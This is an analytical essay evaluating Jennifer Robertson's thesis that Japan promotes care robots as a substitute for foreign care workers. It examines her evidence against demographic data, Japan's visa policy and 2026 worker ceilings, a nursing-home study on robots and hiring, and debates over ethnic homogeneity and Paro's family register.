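# Jennifer Robertson on care robots as a substitute for immigrant labor in aging Japan

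## Robertson's argument and the shortage it addresses

Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world and too few people to care for it. A government can respond by admitting foreign workers, paying carers better, bringing more women into employment, or using machines for some of the work. Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist and historian of Japan at the University of Michigan (emerita since 2020), argues that Japanese politicians and companies have favored machines, partly because robots let them avoid admitting large numbers of foreigners. She first made this argument in 2007 and was still making it in 2020, criticizing both the policy and the publicity around it.

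### Robertson and her texts

Robertson spent ten years of her childhood in the suburbs of Tokyo, where her artist parents had gone to study printmaking. She trained in art history and then in anthropology, and wrote books on a Japanese city and on the Takarazuka theater before she turned to robots. In a 2010 interview, *Tomoko Tamari interviews Jennifer Robertson on robo sexism in Japan*, she said the change needed little explanation because robots had been all over the Japanese mass media and world expositions for a decade.

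Her evidence comes mostly from the people who make and promote robots. In "Robots of the Rising Sun", a 2010 essay in The American Interest, she lists conversations with roboticists, ministry officials, company managers, academics and consumers, visits to laboratories, and a critical reading of data from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. She also interviewed staff and visitors at a robot exposition in Yokohama in 2008. The essay's list does not include care homes. She told Tamari that year that her next big project would study robots in everyday life, outside laboratories and expositions. The early texts are therefore good evidence of what engineers and officials hoped for, but much weaker evidence of what happens when robots are used in nursing homes.

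Robertson first stated the argument in full in a September 2007 article on humanoid robots and the family in the journal *Critical Asian Studies*. It analyzes Innovation 25, the Abe government's plan for Japanese society in 2025. By October she was telling a seminar that Japanese industry prefers robots to foreign laborers because machines do not add to racial tension, according to a university newspaper's report relayed in *Anthropologist examines influence of robots in Japan* (lorenz, 2007). In an essay for *Japan's Declining Population* (Mohr, Schoppa and colleagues, 2008), a Woodrow Wilson Center report, she writes of the "postwar precedents of pursuing automation over replacement migration". Replacement migration is immigration on the scale needed to offset a shrinking or aging population. In the 2010 essay she writes more bluntly that politicians "prefer humanoid robots made in Japan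 to workers from outside of Japan".

In a 2014 article, also in *Critical Asian Studies*, Robertson turned from labor to rights. She asked what it would mean for robots to gain civil status in Japan before human beings, given the state's poor record toward ethnic minorities and foreign residents whose families have lived there for generations. Her 2018 book, *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, argues that promoters imagine and design robots in ways that reinforce conventional sex roles and the political and economic status quo, according to the University of California Press page for the book.

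By then she had also become much more critical of the robots. In 2010 she had repeated, without comment, a forecast that every Japanese household was likely to own at least one robot by 2016. In *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, a July 2018 article for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, she wrote that most robots were still prototypes that interacted with people only under controlled conditions, and that publicity videos were sometimes sped up ten to thirty times. Her later view has held up better. It also changes what the argument can be about, because officials may have preferred robots to migrants for a decade without having any robot that could do a migrant's job.

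Robertson makes the migration argument most concisely in an October 2020 interview, published as *Jennifer Robertson on Roboticization in Japan* (Huang, 2020). Her later work covers robot theater (2021), kinship and technological nationalism (2022), and the robot dog Aibo and surveillance (2023), according to *Jennifer Robertson*, a profile by Tokyo College, the University of Tokyo institute that hosted her for two months in 2023. The 2022 chapter extends the book's thesis that plans for a robotized future present an idealized past as something to restore.

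### The shortage of carers

People aged 65 or over made up 29.3% of Japan's population in 2024, according to *Robots and labor in the service sector*, a study of Japanese nursing homes by Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026). Robertson's 2010 essay put the share at a little over 21%. More than a decade ago, officials projected a shortfall of roughly 380,000 care workers by 2025, and more recent estimates put it at 570,000 by 2040. The care sector has about twice as many job offers per applicant as the Japanese average.

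Robertson usually frames the problem on a larger scale. In 2008 and 2010 she cites demographic estimates from 1995 that Japan would need more than 600,000 immigrants a year for fifty years to keep its labor force at the 1995 level of 87.2 million. "Labor force" is probably a mistake for "working-age population." Leonard Schoppa, a political scientist with an essay in the same 2008 report, gives 87 million as the late-1990s peak of the population aged 15 to 64, many of whom were not in the labor market.

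More important for her argument, this number is far larger than the care shortage. Six hundred thousand people a year for fifty years is 30 million, and Japan had about 128 million inhabitants when she wrote. The entire care gap projected for 2040 is smaller than one year of that migration. A government could refuse replacement migration, as most probably would on those terms, and still recruit enough foreign carers to staff its nursing homes. Evidence that Japan refused replacement migration therefore does not show that it refused foreign carers, but Robertson tends to move from one to the other without comment.

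The shortage persists in good part because of how Japan pays for care. Since 2000 a public scheme, long-term care insurance, has covered eligible people over 40. Local governments assess how much help each person needs, and the state fixes the price of the services. The nursing homes that Eggleston and colleagues describe are nonprofits by law. They cannot charge more than the fixed price, so they compete on location, convenience and perceived quality. They must also keep at least one care worker or nurse for every three residents. A home that is short of staff therefore cannot raise its fees to fund better wages, and the law limits how many residents it can serve with the staff it has.

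Care workers' pay is therefore low, averaging 965 yen an hour in 2017, when the average minimum wage was 902 yen. The work is also physically hard. In a health ministry survey, 14.3% of people who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason. Because the state sets the prices that fund nursing home wages, it is partly responsible for the shortage it proposes to relieve with robots.

Insurance also affects the market for machines. The anthropologist Shawn Bender, who followed care technologies across several countries, told Seaver (2025), in *Shawn Bender on his book, Feeling Machines*, that one of the strongest influences on adoption was whether an insurance system supported the cost, rather than a cultural attitude. This counts against any explanation of Japanese care robots based on Japanese beliefs alone. It only slightly weakens Robertson's argument, because Bender is explaining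 why people adopt a device, while she is mostly explaining why politicians and companies promote one.

### What counts as a care robot

Japanese officials use the term "care robot" broadly. The health ministry defines a care robot as robot technology that either directly aids care workers or helps a frail person become more independent. The economy ministry adds that a robot must sense information, make decisions based on it, and act physically in response. A 2017 health ministry report sorts the devices into ten types: wearable lifting aids, non-wearable lifting aids, mobility aids, toileting aids, monitoring systems, and devices for communication, dementia therapy, rehabilitation, medication, and other purposes.

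This list includes bed monitors as well as talking humanoids. Robertson's early essays focus more narrowly on humanoids that live with a family, mind the children and watch over the grandparents. Her claims are therefore mostly about different robots from those counted in the ministries' figures for nursing homes.

### The argument as five premises

Robertson has not set out her case step by step. Assembled from her essays and interviews, it runs as follows.

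1. Japan lacks workers and carers. This is common ground, and the projections have worsened since she began to write.

2. Since the war, Japan's leaders have preferred automation to replacement migration. As Robertson told Huang, Japan put conscripted laborers and prisoners from China and Korea to work before and during the Second World War, decided afterwards against guest workers, and developed robots for its car factories instead. Her wording in 2008 is more careful: politicians continue this precedent "if by default". That describes a habit, which is easier to establish than a plan. The habit also had exceptions. Keiko Yamanaka, another contributor to the 2008 report, counted some 700,000 de facto immigrant workers in Japan, among them Brazilians of Japanese descent, industrial trainees and people who had overstayed their visas. Yamanaka nonetheless agreed that the government was not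 seriously considering immigration as an answer to population decline.

3. The belief that Japan is ethnically homogeneous makes robots more acceptable than foreigners. A robot brings no foreign customs into the house and, unlike a Korean or Chinese carer, no memories of the war. In 2008 Robertson presents this as a thought that "occurred to" her during interviews with roboticists in early 2007 and in reading about household robots. Two years later it has become the one conclusion to which all her sources lead. Interviews with roboticists are decent evidence of what roboticists think; for the wishes of elderly people she leans on survey data.

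4. The state and companies therefore promote robots for the home and for care. The promotion itself is not in doubt. Robots are complex and expensive, Robertson said in an interview with Daniel White about the book, so their makers depend on state and corporate money, and the machines come to embody the priorities of whoever pays. The trouble is with "therefore". Her own texts supply another motive: the economy ministry expected robots to do for Japan in this century what cars had done in the last, and she quotes Shigeki Sugano, a roboticist at Waseda University, who calls companion robots the next big industry after the car and the computer. A state in search of an export industry might have funded robots whatever it thought of migrants. Sugano did also tell her that Japan's trade agreements of 2002 to 2006 met stubborn opposition because they proposed to bring in foreign labor, which at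 least shows that a leading roboticist had the connection in mind. How much of the spending it explains, she does not establish.

5. This preserves the existing social order and leaves the causes of the shortage untouched. In 2008 Robertson complains that popular and technical writing on robots treats the low birthrate, the lack of workers and the aging of the population as "surface abnormalities" for technology to correct. She would look instead at long hours and unpaid overtime, the cost of schooling, scarce childcare, and the replacement of regular jobs by insecure ones, a list she takes from the New Japan Women's Association. Women are her neglected alternative to both robots and migrants. The share of them in the labor force stood at 55% in 1965 and 49% in 2006, and the official hope was that household robots would free wives to have more children while everything else about their position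 stayed the same. She accordingly calls Innovation 25 a "renovation", and by 2018 she has a word for the whole approach, "retro-tech".

In a note to the 2014 article, Robertson observes that the government's plans for robot assistants do not address the reasons for the lack of carers: too few Japanese want such badly paid work, and a grueling examination in Japanese keeps out trained nurses and carers from abroad. Her criticism that robots leave these causes in place would hold even if officials had never considered immigration, because a lifting device would not make a job at 965 yen an hour much more attractive, except to the extent that it protects the worker's back.

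### What she reports and what she believes

Robertson is easy to misread because she often writes in the voice of the people she is describing. In the 2008 essay she writes, without attribution, that robots can "alleviate the stress of dealing with foreign caretakers". In the same sentence she says that they help perpetuate the myth of a homogeneous nation, and "myth" is her own judgment. Writing with Tamari, she put "troublesome" in quotation marks as a description of migrants and called the ideology of homogeneity "pernicious". James Wright, who did seven months of fieldwork in a Japanese care home that was introducing robots, notes that Robertson cites government surveys showing opposition to foreign caregivers, but that she also warns that such surveys can be used to manipulate opinion.

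In 2010 Robertson writes, as her own view, that most Japanese "seem to have no qualms" about a future in which people and machines merge. She attributes this partly to Shinto, Japan's native religion, which finds vital forces in made objects as well as living things. In 2018 she says she took care not to feed the stereotype of the Japanese as a gadget-obsessed people who would rather have robots than human company. The 2010 essay does feed that stereotype somewhat. Where the two texts conflict, the later one deserves more weight because in it she looks more closely at what the machines can do.

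Robertson is not opposed to robots as such. She told Huang that they mostly take jobs people probably do not want. She finds humanoids unstable and impractical, but says that robotic toilets and bathtubs have been "incredibly useful" in eldercare, along with Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby harp seal. In these remarks she does not propose replacing carers. Wenger (2021), in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, reads the book as a sustained critique of the idea that technology will fix social problems, and this reading also fits Robertson's essays and interviews.

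## Robots as an alternative to admitting foreign workers

Robertson's claim that Japan prefers robots to migrants can be about policy or practice. As policy, it means that officials promote or fund robots so that they need to admit fewer foreign workers. In practice, it means that robots do work in care homes that managers would otherwise have hired foreigners to do. Either can happen without the other. A ministry might spend heavily on robots to avoid immigration and end up with machines that nobody uses. A manager with no view on immigration might install bed monitors, find that the night shift needs one fewer person, and never advertise the job that a Vietnamese carer would have taken. Plans and budgets are evidence about policy, as is nearly all the evidence Robertson gives. Evidence about practice would come from staffing records.

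### Factories, Innovation 25 and the $26 billion

Robertson cites the postwar car industry as a precedent for choosing robots over guest workers. In The American Interest she reports that Japan had 295 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, against 169 in Singapore, the next highest. The precedent is suggestive, but she cites no document in which an official or a car maker weighed robots against guest workers, and manufacturers had other reasons to automate. She told Huang that even in the car industry, people still do about half of the work. Nursing homes are also much harder to automate than assembly lines, because robots would have to handle frail people, whose positions vary.

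In Robertson's account, this habit became a national plan with Innovation 25, which she says set aside $26 billion over ten years for robot technology. This figure is doubtful. Her note for it cites her own 2007 article and a popular book on robots, not a budget. The opening chapters of the Government of Japan's *Long-term Strategic Guidelines “Innovation 25”* (2007), which set out the plan's aims and its picture of 2025, contain no budget for robots.

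The sum is also out of proportion to the industry. Takahashi (2007) put the Japanese robot market at around ¥600 billion a year, roughly $5 billion at the time, so $2.6 billion a year would have equaled about half of all robot sales. Japan now wants ten million AI robots in operation by 2040. Government support for the main AI project behind that aim might reach ¥1 trillion ($6.1 billion) over five years, according to eWeek's *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*. That averages less than half the yearly amount Robertson reports for 2007. Her figure may cover much more than robots, and it should carry little weight until someone traces it to a budget.

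The plan gives her thesis some support. Its drafters expected the working-age population to fall by up to 13.5 million by 2025, and warned that growth would slow unless women and older people joined the workforce or productivity improved. As Robertson would predict, they did not mention immigration as a remedy.

But in their picture of 2025, living with people of other nationalities is an ordinary part of life, and the number of foreigners coming to Japan and doing well there is "dramatically on the rise". They wrote most about highly educated foreigners, for whom they saw the world's countries competing, and much less about the kind of worker who might staff a nursing home.

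Robots appear only three times in that chapter: as an advanced care machine, as home robots that cut the time spent on housework, and as workers in dangerous jobs. They are more prominent in the story of the fictional Inobe family, which the government used to illustrate the plan.

### Women's labor as the third option

Robertson's third option, besides robots and migrants, was to stop disregarding women, whom she calls "a talented and vital labor force". She notes that the share of married women under fifty who worked full time had fallen since 2000, while the share who worked part time had risen.

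Officials had not overlooked women, however. The first economic effect that the Government of Japan expected from innovation was a larger labor force, with more women and older people working. It also promised flexible working and a better balance between work and family. In the plan's chapter on 2025, officials expected people to spend the time saved by home robots on local activities and self-development, whereas Robertson describes an official hope that they would have more children. Her criticism is less accurate as a description of the plan than as a prediction that politicians would find robots easier to deliver than equality at work.

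The third option is also smaller in nursing care than in the economy as a whole. Women already hold 71.9% of care jobs in residential and similar facilities, according to the Cabinet of Japan's decision *特定技能の在留資格に係る制度の運用に関する方針及び育成就労に係る制度の運用に関する方針* (January 2026), which also sets ceilings on foreign workers. Women who take paid jobs have less time to look after their parents at home, which increases the need for paid carers.

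Higher pay might attract more men and women to care work, and Robertson's 2014 remark that too few Japanese want such badly paid work still applies. The government has since raised the fees it pays care providers to fund increases in base pay of 2.5% in fiscal 2024 and 2.0% in fiscal 2025. Average monthly pay for full-time care workers rose by 4.3%, or about ¥14,000, in fiscal 2024, and the share of care workers leaving their jobs each year fell from 15.4% in 2019 to 12.4% in 2024. Higher pay has probably helped to keep staff, but the shortage is far from over. In fiscal 2024, employers were still offering 4.08 jobs for every applicant, and at least two in every prefecture.

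### How Japan opened care work to foreigners

The main objection to Robertson's thesis is that Japan did admit foreign carers, in growing numbers. The first official channel was through trade agreements called Economic Partnership Agreements, under which Japan began to accept nurses and care workers from Indonesia in 2008, the Philippines in 2009 and Vietnam in 2014. According to Sugano, opponents of similar trade agreements objected to "importing" foreign labor.

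This channel stayed narrow, partly because, as Robertson noted in 2014, candidates had to pass a national qualifying examination in Japanese to settle in the job. Eggleston and colleagues report that a substantial share of the foreign nurses who passed the national nursing examination between 2008 and 2019 later left Japan because of workplace culture, language requirements and demanding conditions. At this stage, Japan had arguably admitted foreign carers in principle while keeping most of them out.

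That description became much less accurate after 2017, when the government created a residence status for foreigners who qualify as certified care workers and opened its trainee program to nursing care. In 2019 it added the Specified Skilled Worker visa, which removed the obstacle Robertson had identified. Applicants for the visa's first tier, Type 1, must pass a skills test, show elementary Japanese, and pass a test of the Japanese used in care, but they do not need the national qualification.

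By the end of 2025, 390,296 people held the Specified Skilled Worker visa across all sectors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Specified Skilled Workers Hit Record 390,296* (2026). The latest count for nursing care was 74,745 at the end of March 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *特定技能１号の受入れ見込数及び在留者数について* (2026). This was 26,332 (54%) more than a year earlier, the largest increase in any sector. The count omits foreign carers who came as trainees, under the partnership agreements or with the certified care worker status.

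Robertson did not adjust her argument to these changes. When she told Huang in October 2020 that Japan was "immigrant unfriendly" and still pursued automation over replacement migration, she did not mention the new visa, which was then eighteen months old. The growth of Japan's foreign population also weighs against her argument. The Tokyo Regional Immigration Services Bureau's *これだけは押さえたい！外国人雇用と入管法の基礎* (2026) gives 4,125,395 foreign residents at the end of 2025, or 3.35% of the population, up by about 356,000 in a year. The total includes students and family members, not all of whom work. Even so, the annual increase is nearly 60% of the 600,000 immigrants a year that Robertson once cited as necessary to keep the labor force constant.

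Robertson's account still holds in part. Japan's visa rules are hard to reconcile with a refusal to admit foreign labor, but they fit better with a reluctance to accept foreigners as permanent members of society. A Type 1 visa lasts at most five years. Type 2 allows workers to bring their families and in effect to stay indefinitely, but nursing care is one of five sectors it does not cover. Carers who want to remain must instead pass the national examination and move to certified care worker status. Japan has thus built something close to the guest worker system that, according to Robertson, it rejected after the war.

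### The ceilings of January 2026

Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, has taken a harder line on immigration than her recent predecessors. She also has a long connection with robot policy. As minister for innovation, she was responsible for the council that prepared Innovation 25, according to the website of the Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet. Yet on January 23, 2026, her cabinet agreed to accept up to 1,231,900 foreign workers through fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Accept Up to 1.23 M. Foreign Workers through FY 2028* (2026). The total allows for up to 805,700 workers on the Type 1 visa and up to 426,200 in a training program that replaces the old trainee program in April 2027.

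The government's harder line shows in its limits on these numbers. It put a ceiling on the program that replaced the old trainee program, which had none. It also cut the total for the Type 1 visa from the 820,000 set in March 2024, even though it added three sectors. It enforces these ceilings. In March 2026, it announced a temporary stop to approvals for restaurant workers because that sector was close to its cap. The decision on care also instructs the health ministry to watch for crime and disappearances among foreign care workers, and to help ensure that they pay their taxes and social contributions.

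The Ministry of Justice's *分野別運用方針の主要な記載事項* lists the ceilings on foreign nursing care workers of March 2024 (135,000) and January 2026 (126,900). The new training program adds places for 33,800 care workers, for a total of 160,700. This total exceeds the 2024 ceiling only because it includes trainees, whom the 2024 ceiling did not cover. Without trainees, the care ceiling fell by 6%, while the overall ceiling fell by just under 2%.

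The government's reason for the overall cut is close to Robertson's thesis. It said that a lower number was achievable through higher productivity, including more use of digital technology, according to a Kyodo News report relayed in the Times of Oman's *Japan to overhaul foreign labour system with new 426,000 worker cap*. The Ministry of Justice also cites further efforts to recruit within Japan. For nursing care, the Cabinet of Japan sets out the calculation. It expects a need for 2,357,300 care workers in fiscal 2028 and a shortage of 259,300. From this it subtracts 47,100 for productivity gains from care robots, information technology and similar measures, and 51,500 for extra recruitment in Japan through better pay and the employment of women and older people:

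259,300 − 47,100 − 51,500 = 160,700

Officials subtract the labor they expect technology to save and set the ceiling on foreign workers at the remaining shortage, so each additional carer's worth of work saved lowers the number of foreigners they plan to admit by one. This is better evidence that policy treats robots as a substitute for migrants than anything in Robertson's essays, because both enter the same calculation. Foreign workers are also the last option under the rules, since a sector qualifies for them only if a serious shortage remains after efforts to raise productivity and recruit at home.

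Foreign workers are to fill 62% of the expected shortage, recruitment in Japan 20%, and technology 18%. Japan's leaders may still prefer robots to migrants, but they do not expect robots to fill most of the shortage.

The technology figure looks more like an assumption than a forecast, because officials appear to have applied a round percentage to the whole workforce rather than adding up what particular devices can do. The cabinet describes the figure as a productivity gain of about 2% over five years, and 2% of the workforce of 2,357,300 is 47,146. Not all of the gain comes from robots. The cabinet cites evidence that 75.4% of care providers use software daily to enter and share residents' records, and that 70.1% of residential facilities use bed sensors daily. About half of providers reported that such technology eased the workload. None of it requires a humanoid, and record-keeping software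 does not meet the economy ministry's definition of a robot.

The lower ceiling might still leave care homes with fewer staff. At the end of March 2026, visa holders in care filled 58.9% of the 126,900 places it allows. If their number keeps growing by about 26,000 a year, they will fill the rest around March 2028, a year before the period ends. From then on, homes would have to do without the workers who could have filled the 8,100 places removed in January, whether or not the expected productivity gains had arrived.

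### What happened to hiring in nursing homes

The best available evidence on whether robots replace foreign carers comes from Eggleston and colleagues, who analyzed a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes. Of these homes, 223 used at least one robot. Monitoring devices were the most common kind, in 14.9% of homes, and only 2.8% had communication robots.

Homes with robots were more likely than homes without robots to employ foreign workers (20.8% versus 14.3%) and to plan to hire them (40.5% versus 29.7%). If robots simply replaced foreign workers, homes with robots should have employed fewer of them.

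This comparison does not show that robots lead homes to hire foreigners. Homes with robots were larger, and they were more likely to have a personnel manager (68% versus 58%) and to have tried to keep staff by improving wages (59% versus 45%). A capable manager facing a shortage may well try robots and foreign recruitment at the same time. To separate the effect of the robots from that of the manager, the economists needed something that made some homes more likely to get robots but did not otherwise affect whom they hired.

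They used subsidies. From 2015 some of Japan's prefectures began to pay part of the cost of care robots, typically half, up to ¥100,000 per robot in 2017. Each prefecture planned how many robots it would support, and these plans ranged from none to more than one per nursing home. The planned number per home is what economists call an instrument: a source of variation, outside the control of the individual home, that helps to isolate cause. The method has two steps, shown here in simplified form:

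1. Robot use = *a* + *b* × (planned subsidized robots per home) + other characteristics of the home and prefecture
2. Hiring = *c* + *d* × (robot use predicted by step 1) + the same other characteristics

The coefficient *d* measures the effect of robots on hiring. In the first step, the subsidies had a clear effect on robot use. One more planned robot per home raised the probability that a home used robots by about 43 percentage points. The second step assumes that the subsidy plans affected hiring only through robots, which nobody can test fully. Some evidence supports this assumption. Labor market conditions were similar in prefectures with and without subsidies, and 43 of the 47 prefectures had introduced subsidies by 2019, so the difference in 2017 was largely one of timing. But the robot subsidies came out of a broader fund for improving care, so a prefecture that planned for many robots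 might also have been more active in other ways, although the economists accounted for whether it subsidized recruitment.

The estimate of *d* for the employment of foreign workers was −0.038, with a standard error of 0.133. Taken at face value, this means robots lowered the chance that a home employed any foreigners by about 4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 30 points to a rise of roughly 22. Only about 16% of the homes employed foreigners, so although the study found no effect, it could not rule out that robots ended the employment of foreigners altogether or more than doubled the share of homes that employed them. The study also found no effect on plans to hire foreigners, but that estimate, −0.029 with a standard error of 0.130, is just as imprecise. Because the study recorded only whether a home employed foreigners, not how many, it could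 not detect whether a home hired two instead of five.

The estimates for total staff are more precise. Robot use raised the number of care workers by about 28% and the number of nurses by about 39%. All the increase was among non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits; the estimates for regular staff were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. Stanford's account of the research, *How robots are easing Japan's elder care worker shortage*, presents this as evidence that robots increase employment without displacing workers.

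The paper itself is more cautious, with good reason. The survey counted people rather than hours, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have grown. The 28% estimate is also surprisingly large. A simple comparison, adjusted for the same characteristics, shows only about 4% more care workers in homes with robots, a difference that could be due to chance. The economists suggest that homes with the worst hiring problems were more likely to adopt robots, which would hide a positive effect in the simple comparison. That is plausible, but the gap between 4% and 28% is a lot for it to explain. The finding that robots did not reduce the number of staff seems more reliable than the 28% estimate.

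Robots could still substitute for foreign carers even if total staffing rises. If lifting aids and monitors make Japanese carers more willing to stay or to work part-time, managers have fewer vacancies to offer foreigners, so some are never hired even though none lose their jobs. James Wright suggests, based on his fieldwork, that robots may instead make it easier to hire migrants. The 2017 data are consistent with a very wide range of effects, including both of these.

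The survey's date is its most serious limitation for Robertson's question. In 2017, managers had few legal ways to recruit foreign carers. The partnership agreements brought in small numbers, the trainee program was only just opening to care, and the Specified Skilled Worker visa was two years away. Many managers were planning to hire foreigners they could not yet easily recruit. Testing whether robots substitute for migrants requires data from homes that could choose either, collected after 2019 and including the number of foreign staff and the hours they work.

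## Ethnic homogeneity and the claim that robots are preferred to foreigners

Robertson argues that the preference for robots over foreign carers comes from ideas of nationhood. In her account, many Japanese think of Japan as one people made up of households, and a Japanese-made robot can join a household without disturbing that picture, while a foreign carer cannot. Staffing records might show whether robots replace foreign carers, but not why anyone would want them to. Her evidence comes largely from a government story about a family of the future, a family register for a robot seal, and surveys of what elderly people want.

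### Homogeneity as an ideology

In The American Interest, Robertson calls Japan's ethnic homogeneity a "tenacious (if mythical) ideology". She says it leaves out groups such as the indigenous Ainu of the north, Okinawans, and resident Koreans and Chinese. She thinks that limiting the number of foreigners reinforces the belief, which in turn makes people wary of foreigners.

Resident Koreans are the largest of these minorities. Robertson's 2014 article puts them at around 900,000, counting people who came to Japan, by force or otherwise, during its colonial rule of Korea (1910–1945) and their descendants. Their legal history fits badly with the idea of a nation defined by descent, because officials decided who was Japanese by family register, whatever a person's ancestry. Jones, a law professor in Kyoto, writes in *The Robot Koseki* (2019) that colonial Japan kept separate registers for Korea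 and Taiwan. When the peace treaty took effect in 1952, the justice ministry ruled that everyone in those registers had lost Japanese nationality. This included ethnic Japanese who had married into Korean families, but not Koreans who had married into Japanese ones.

Robertson argued in 2010 that robots are preferred because they bring no cultural differences and, unlike East Asian workers, no "smoldering wartime memories". The second reason applies to fewer carers, because the trade agreements that first brought foreign carers to Japan were with Indonesia, the Philippines and Vietnam. Japan occupied all three during the war, so there were memories there too, but Robertson was referring to East Asians.

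Robertson argues elsewhere that designers build conventional Japanese sex roles into their robots, which also complicates the first reason. If she is right, robots would appeal because they come with a familiar culture rather than none.

### The Inobe family

The household matters to this argument because Robertson thinks it can absorb robots. She means the *ie*, the traditional household of several generations under one head. According to McCoy (2016), a university report in *Research*, she told an audience in Alaska that the *ie* works much like a small corporation. A family may adopt unrelated Japanese adults who can manage its affairs or contribute to its welfare, and a childless couple might adopt a younger couple to produce the next generation. Membership depends on what a person does for the household as well as on blood. By that logic, a useful robot could belong too. Daniel Métraux,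 in a 2019 review of *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, reports that Robertson expects humanoids to enter homes as adopted members.

The ie explains how a household could welcome a robot, but not why it would turn away a foreign carer, who can do far more for it. By itself, the ie would seem to favor the carer. Robertson therefore needs the belief in ethnic homogeneity to explain why outsiders may join only if they are Japanese.

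Robertson's main illustration is the fictional Inobe family of Innovation 25. The family's name comes from *inobēshon*, the Japanese rendering of "innovation". The government also published the story as a graphic book in 2007. In it, a married couple lives with their children and parents, among robots that range from a humanoid housekeeper to kitchen appliances. The robots relieve the wife of housework and care for the young and old, and she can keep her career by working from home. In her article for the Society for East Asian Anthropology, Robertson finds an unstated assumption in the story that women will be more willing to marry, have more children and live with their in-laws if machines do the chores.

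The law supports her view that this picture is backward-looking. Before the war, a single family register could hold three or four generations under a head who could approve marriages and decide where members lived. The reforms of the American occupation abolished that position. Jones explains that American officials wanted to register individuals and accepted a family register only if it covered no more than two generations. The three generations of Inobes could therefore live together, but they could not all be on one register. The nostalgia also extended beyond the comic book. Robertson noted in 2014 that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had drafted a constitution calling the household the "natural and basic unit of society".

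In the story, surveillance technology helps to track down a kidnapper, whom Robertson finds "suggestively foreign", as Wright notes. If Robertson is right, the story shows a family living happily with its robots and endangered by an outsider. But by writing "suggestively" she concedes that the description leaves room for doubt, and the same plan presents living with people of other nationalities as an ordinary part of life in 2025. A single character is weak evidence of what the plan's drafters thought about foreign carers.

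### Paro's family register

Japanese people use the koseki, or family register, to prove their parentage, marriages and children. They can also use it to prove their nationality, because only Japanese nationals have one. A foreigner who marries a Japanese citizen appears only as a note in the spouse's register. But the register does not divide people by ethnic group, so Ainu, Okinawans and naturalized Koreans have registers like anyone else's.

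In 2010 Paro, the robot seal, received a koseki (family register) that named its inventor, Takanori Shibata, as its father. In a 2016 talk in Alaska, Robertson said that having a Japanese father entitled Paro to a koseki, "confirming that robots have an avenue to citizenship." By 2018 she was calling the document "gimmicky", but she still concluded from it that the way people and robots live together depends on how they bond, and that the ie (household) shapes those bonds.

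The document's issuer is unclear. McCoy's report and the version of it in the Anchorage Daily News both attribute the document to "the government", while Robertson's 2018 article does not name an issuer. Municipal mayors administer family registers under the *Family Register Act* (1947; Japanese Law Translation), so a town hall is a more likely source than a national ministry, though if the document was made for publicity, it may not have come from a registry at all.

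Whoever issued it, the robot seal's koseki almost certainly had no legal force. A real register can record only the family relationships between people that the Civil Code provides for. Registrars also apply the rules strictly and probably would not have accepted a robot. One refused to register a baby under the name Akuma, meaning "devil", and the Supreme Court upheld the rejection of another child's birth report because the parents would not tick a box saying whether the child was born in or out of wedlock.

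The details do not fit either. A newborn joins a parent's register rather than receiving its own. A register also identifies particular individuals, but there are thousands of Paros. McCoy gives the registered birthday as November 7, 2010, but Nishio, Hori and colleagues, including Shibata, report in *A Survey on Recognition of Mental Commitment Robot PARO in Japan* (2019) that Paro had been on sale in Japan since 2005.

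Jones' article is indirect evidence on the same point. Jones presents a koseki for robots as a proposal for the future. Its main purpose would be to identify who is responsible when a robot causes harm, such as its maker, programmer or owner. Jones compares robots to "perpetual children" for this purpose and considers talk of their personhood largely speculative. Even a working register on this model would not give robots rights.

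Other cases are more obviously symbolic. Riyoko Shibe and Paul Tebble, reviewing Robertson's book for the Japan Society, mention family registers and special residency permits for Paro and the cartoon characters Astro Boy and Doraemon. In 2017 Tokyo's Shibuya ward gave a special residence certificate to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot with no body and the persona of a seven-year-old boy, according to Dawn's *Chatty 7-year-old 'Artificial Intelligence' boy granted residency in Tokyo* (2017). Saudi Arabia had granted citizenship to a robot a few days earlier, so a government can see the publicity value of such a gesture without the ie or any particular idea of the Japanese nation.

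### The standing of robots and of foreigners

Paro's koseki does not support Robertson's 2014 suggestion, taken as a legal claim, that robots might gain civil status before some human beings. Foreign residents can marry, own property and go to court, while Paro is property. Since 2012, foreign residents have also been included in Japan's residence register, which is separate from the koseki and increasingly important in administration. Shibuya's foreign residents were therefore already legally registered when the ward gave its chatbot a ceremonial registration.

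Foreigners can also become Japanese citizens, contrary to the statement in McCoy's report that "the foreign-born cannot become citizens". Jones explains that a foreigner who naturalizes gives up other nationalities and can then have a koseki (family register). The mistake is probably McCoy's, since Robertson had written two years earlier that a third of resident Koreans had naturalized. In the talk, Robertson gave the example of a Korean man who had married into a Japanese family and was only an addendum in its register. That is accurate as long as he keeps his nationality. Marriage alone does not make him Japanese, although it could have under the pre-1947 system.

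Robertson's complaint about the treatment of foreign residents does not depend on robots. The requirements for naturalization may seem strange to a Korean family that has lived in Japan for generations and whose members were Japanese nationals until 1952. The Japanese text of the constitution grants rights to *kokumin*, or nationals, so the Supreme Court has had to decide how far those rights extend to anyone else. Her 2014 article cites a news report of a Supreme Court ruling that foreign residents cannot claim welfare benefits.

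The comparison holds only as a contrast in symbolic welcome. People were happy to give a robot seal a Japanese father and a place in a family register (koseki), even if only in play, while a foreign son-in-law appears as a note in the margin. This is fair evidence of whom people find it easy to imagine as family. It is much weaker evidence about policy, because registering the robot did not commit anyone to paying it a pension, letting it vote or admitting its relatives.

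### The surveys behind the preference

Robertson uses survey data as well as symbols. She writes in 2010 that elderly Japanese ranked robots after their own children as carers but ahead of foreigners, citing a survey from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. This is her most direct evidence that the people who need care share the preference she attributes to politicians.

The evidence is hard to assess. Her note lists a December 2005 article in The Economist on Japan's humanoid robots, a 2008 Japanese book on humanoids edited by Seiji Matsumoto, and a chapter on trade agreements, which presumably supports her next sentence. It cites no publication by the ministry. She also does not give the question's wording, the number of respondents, or the date.

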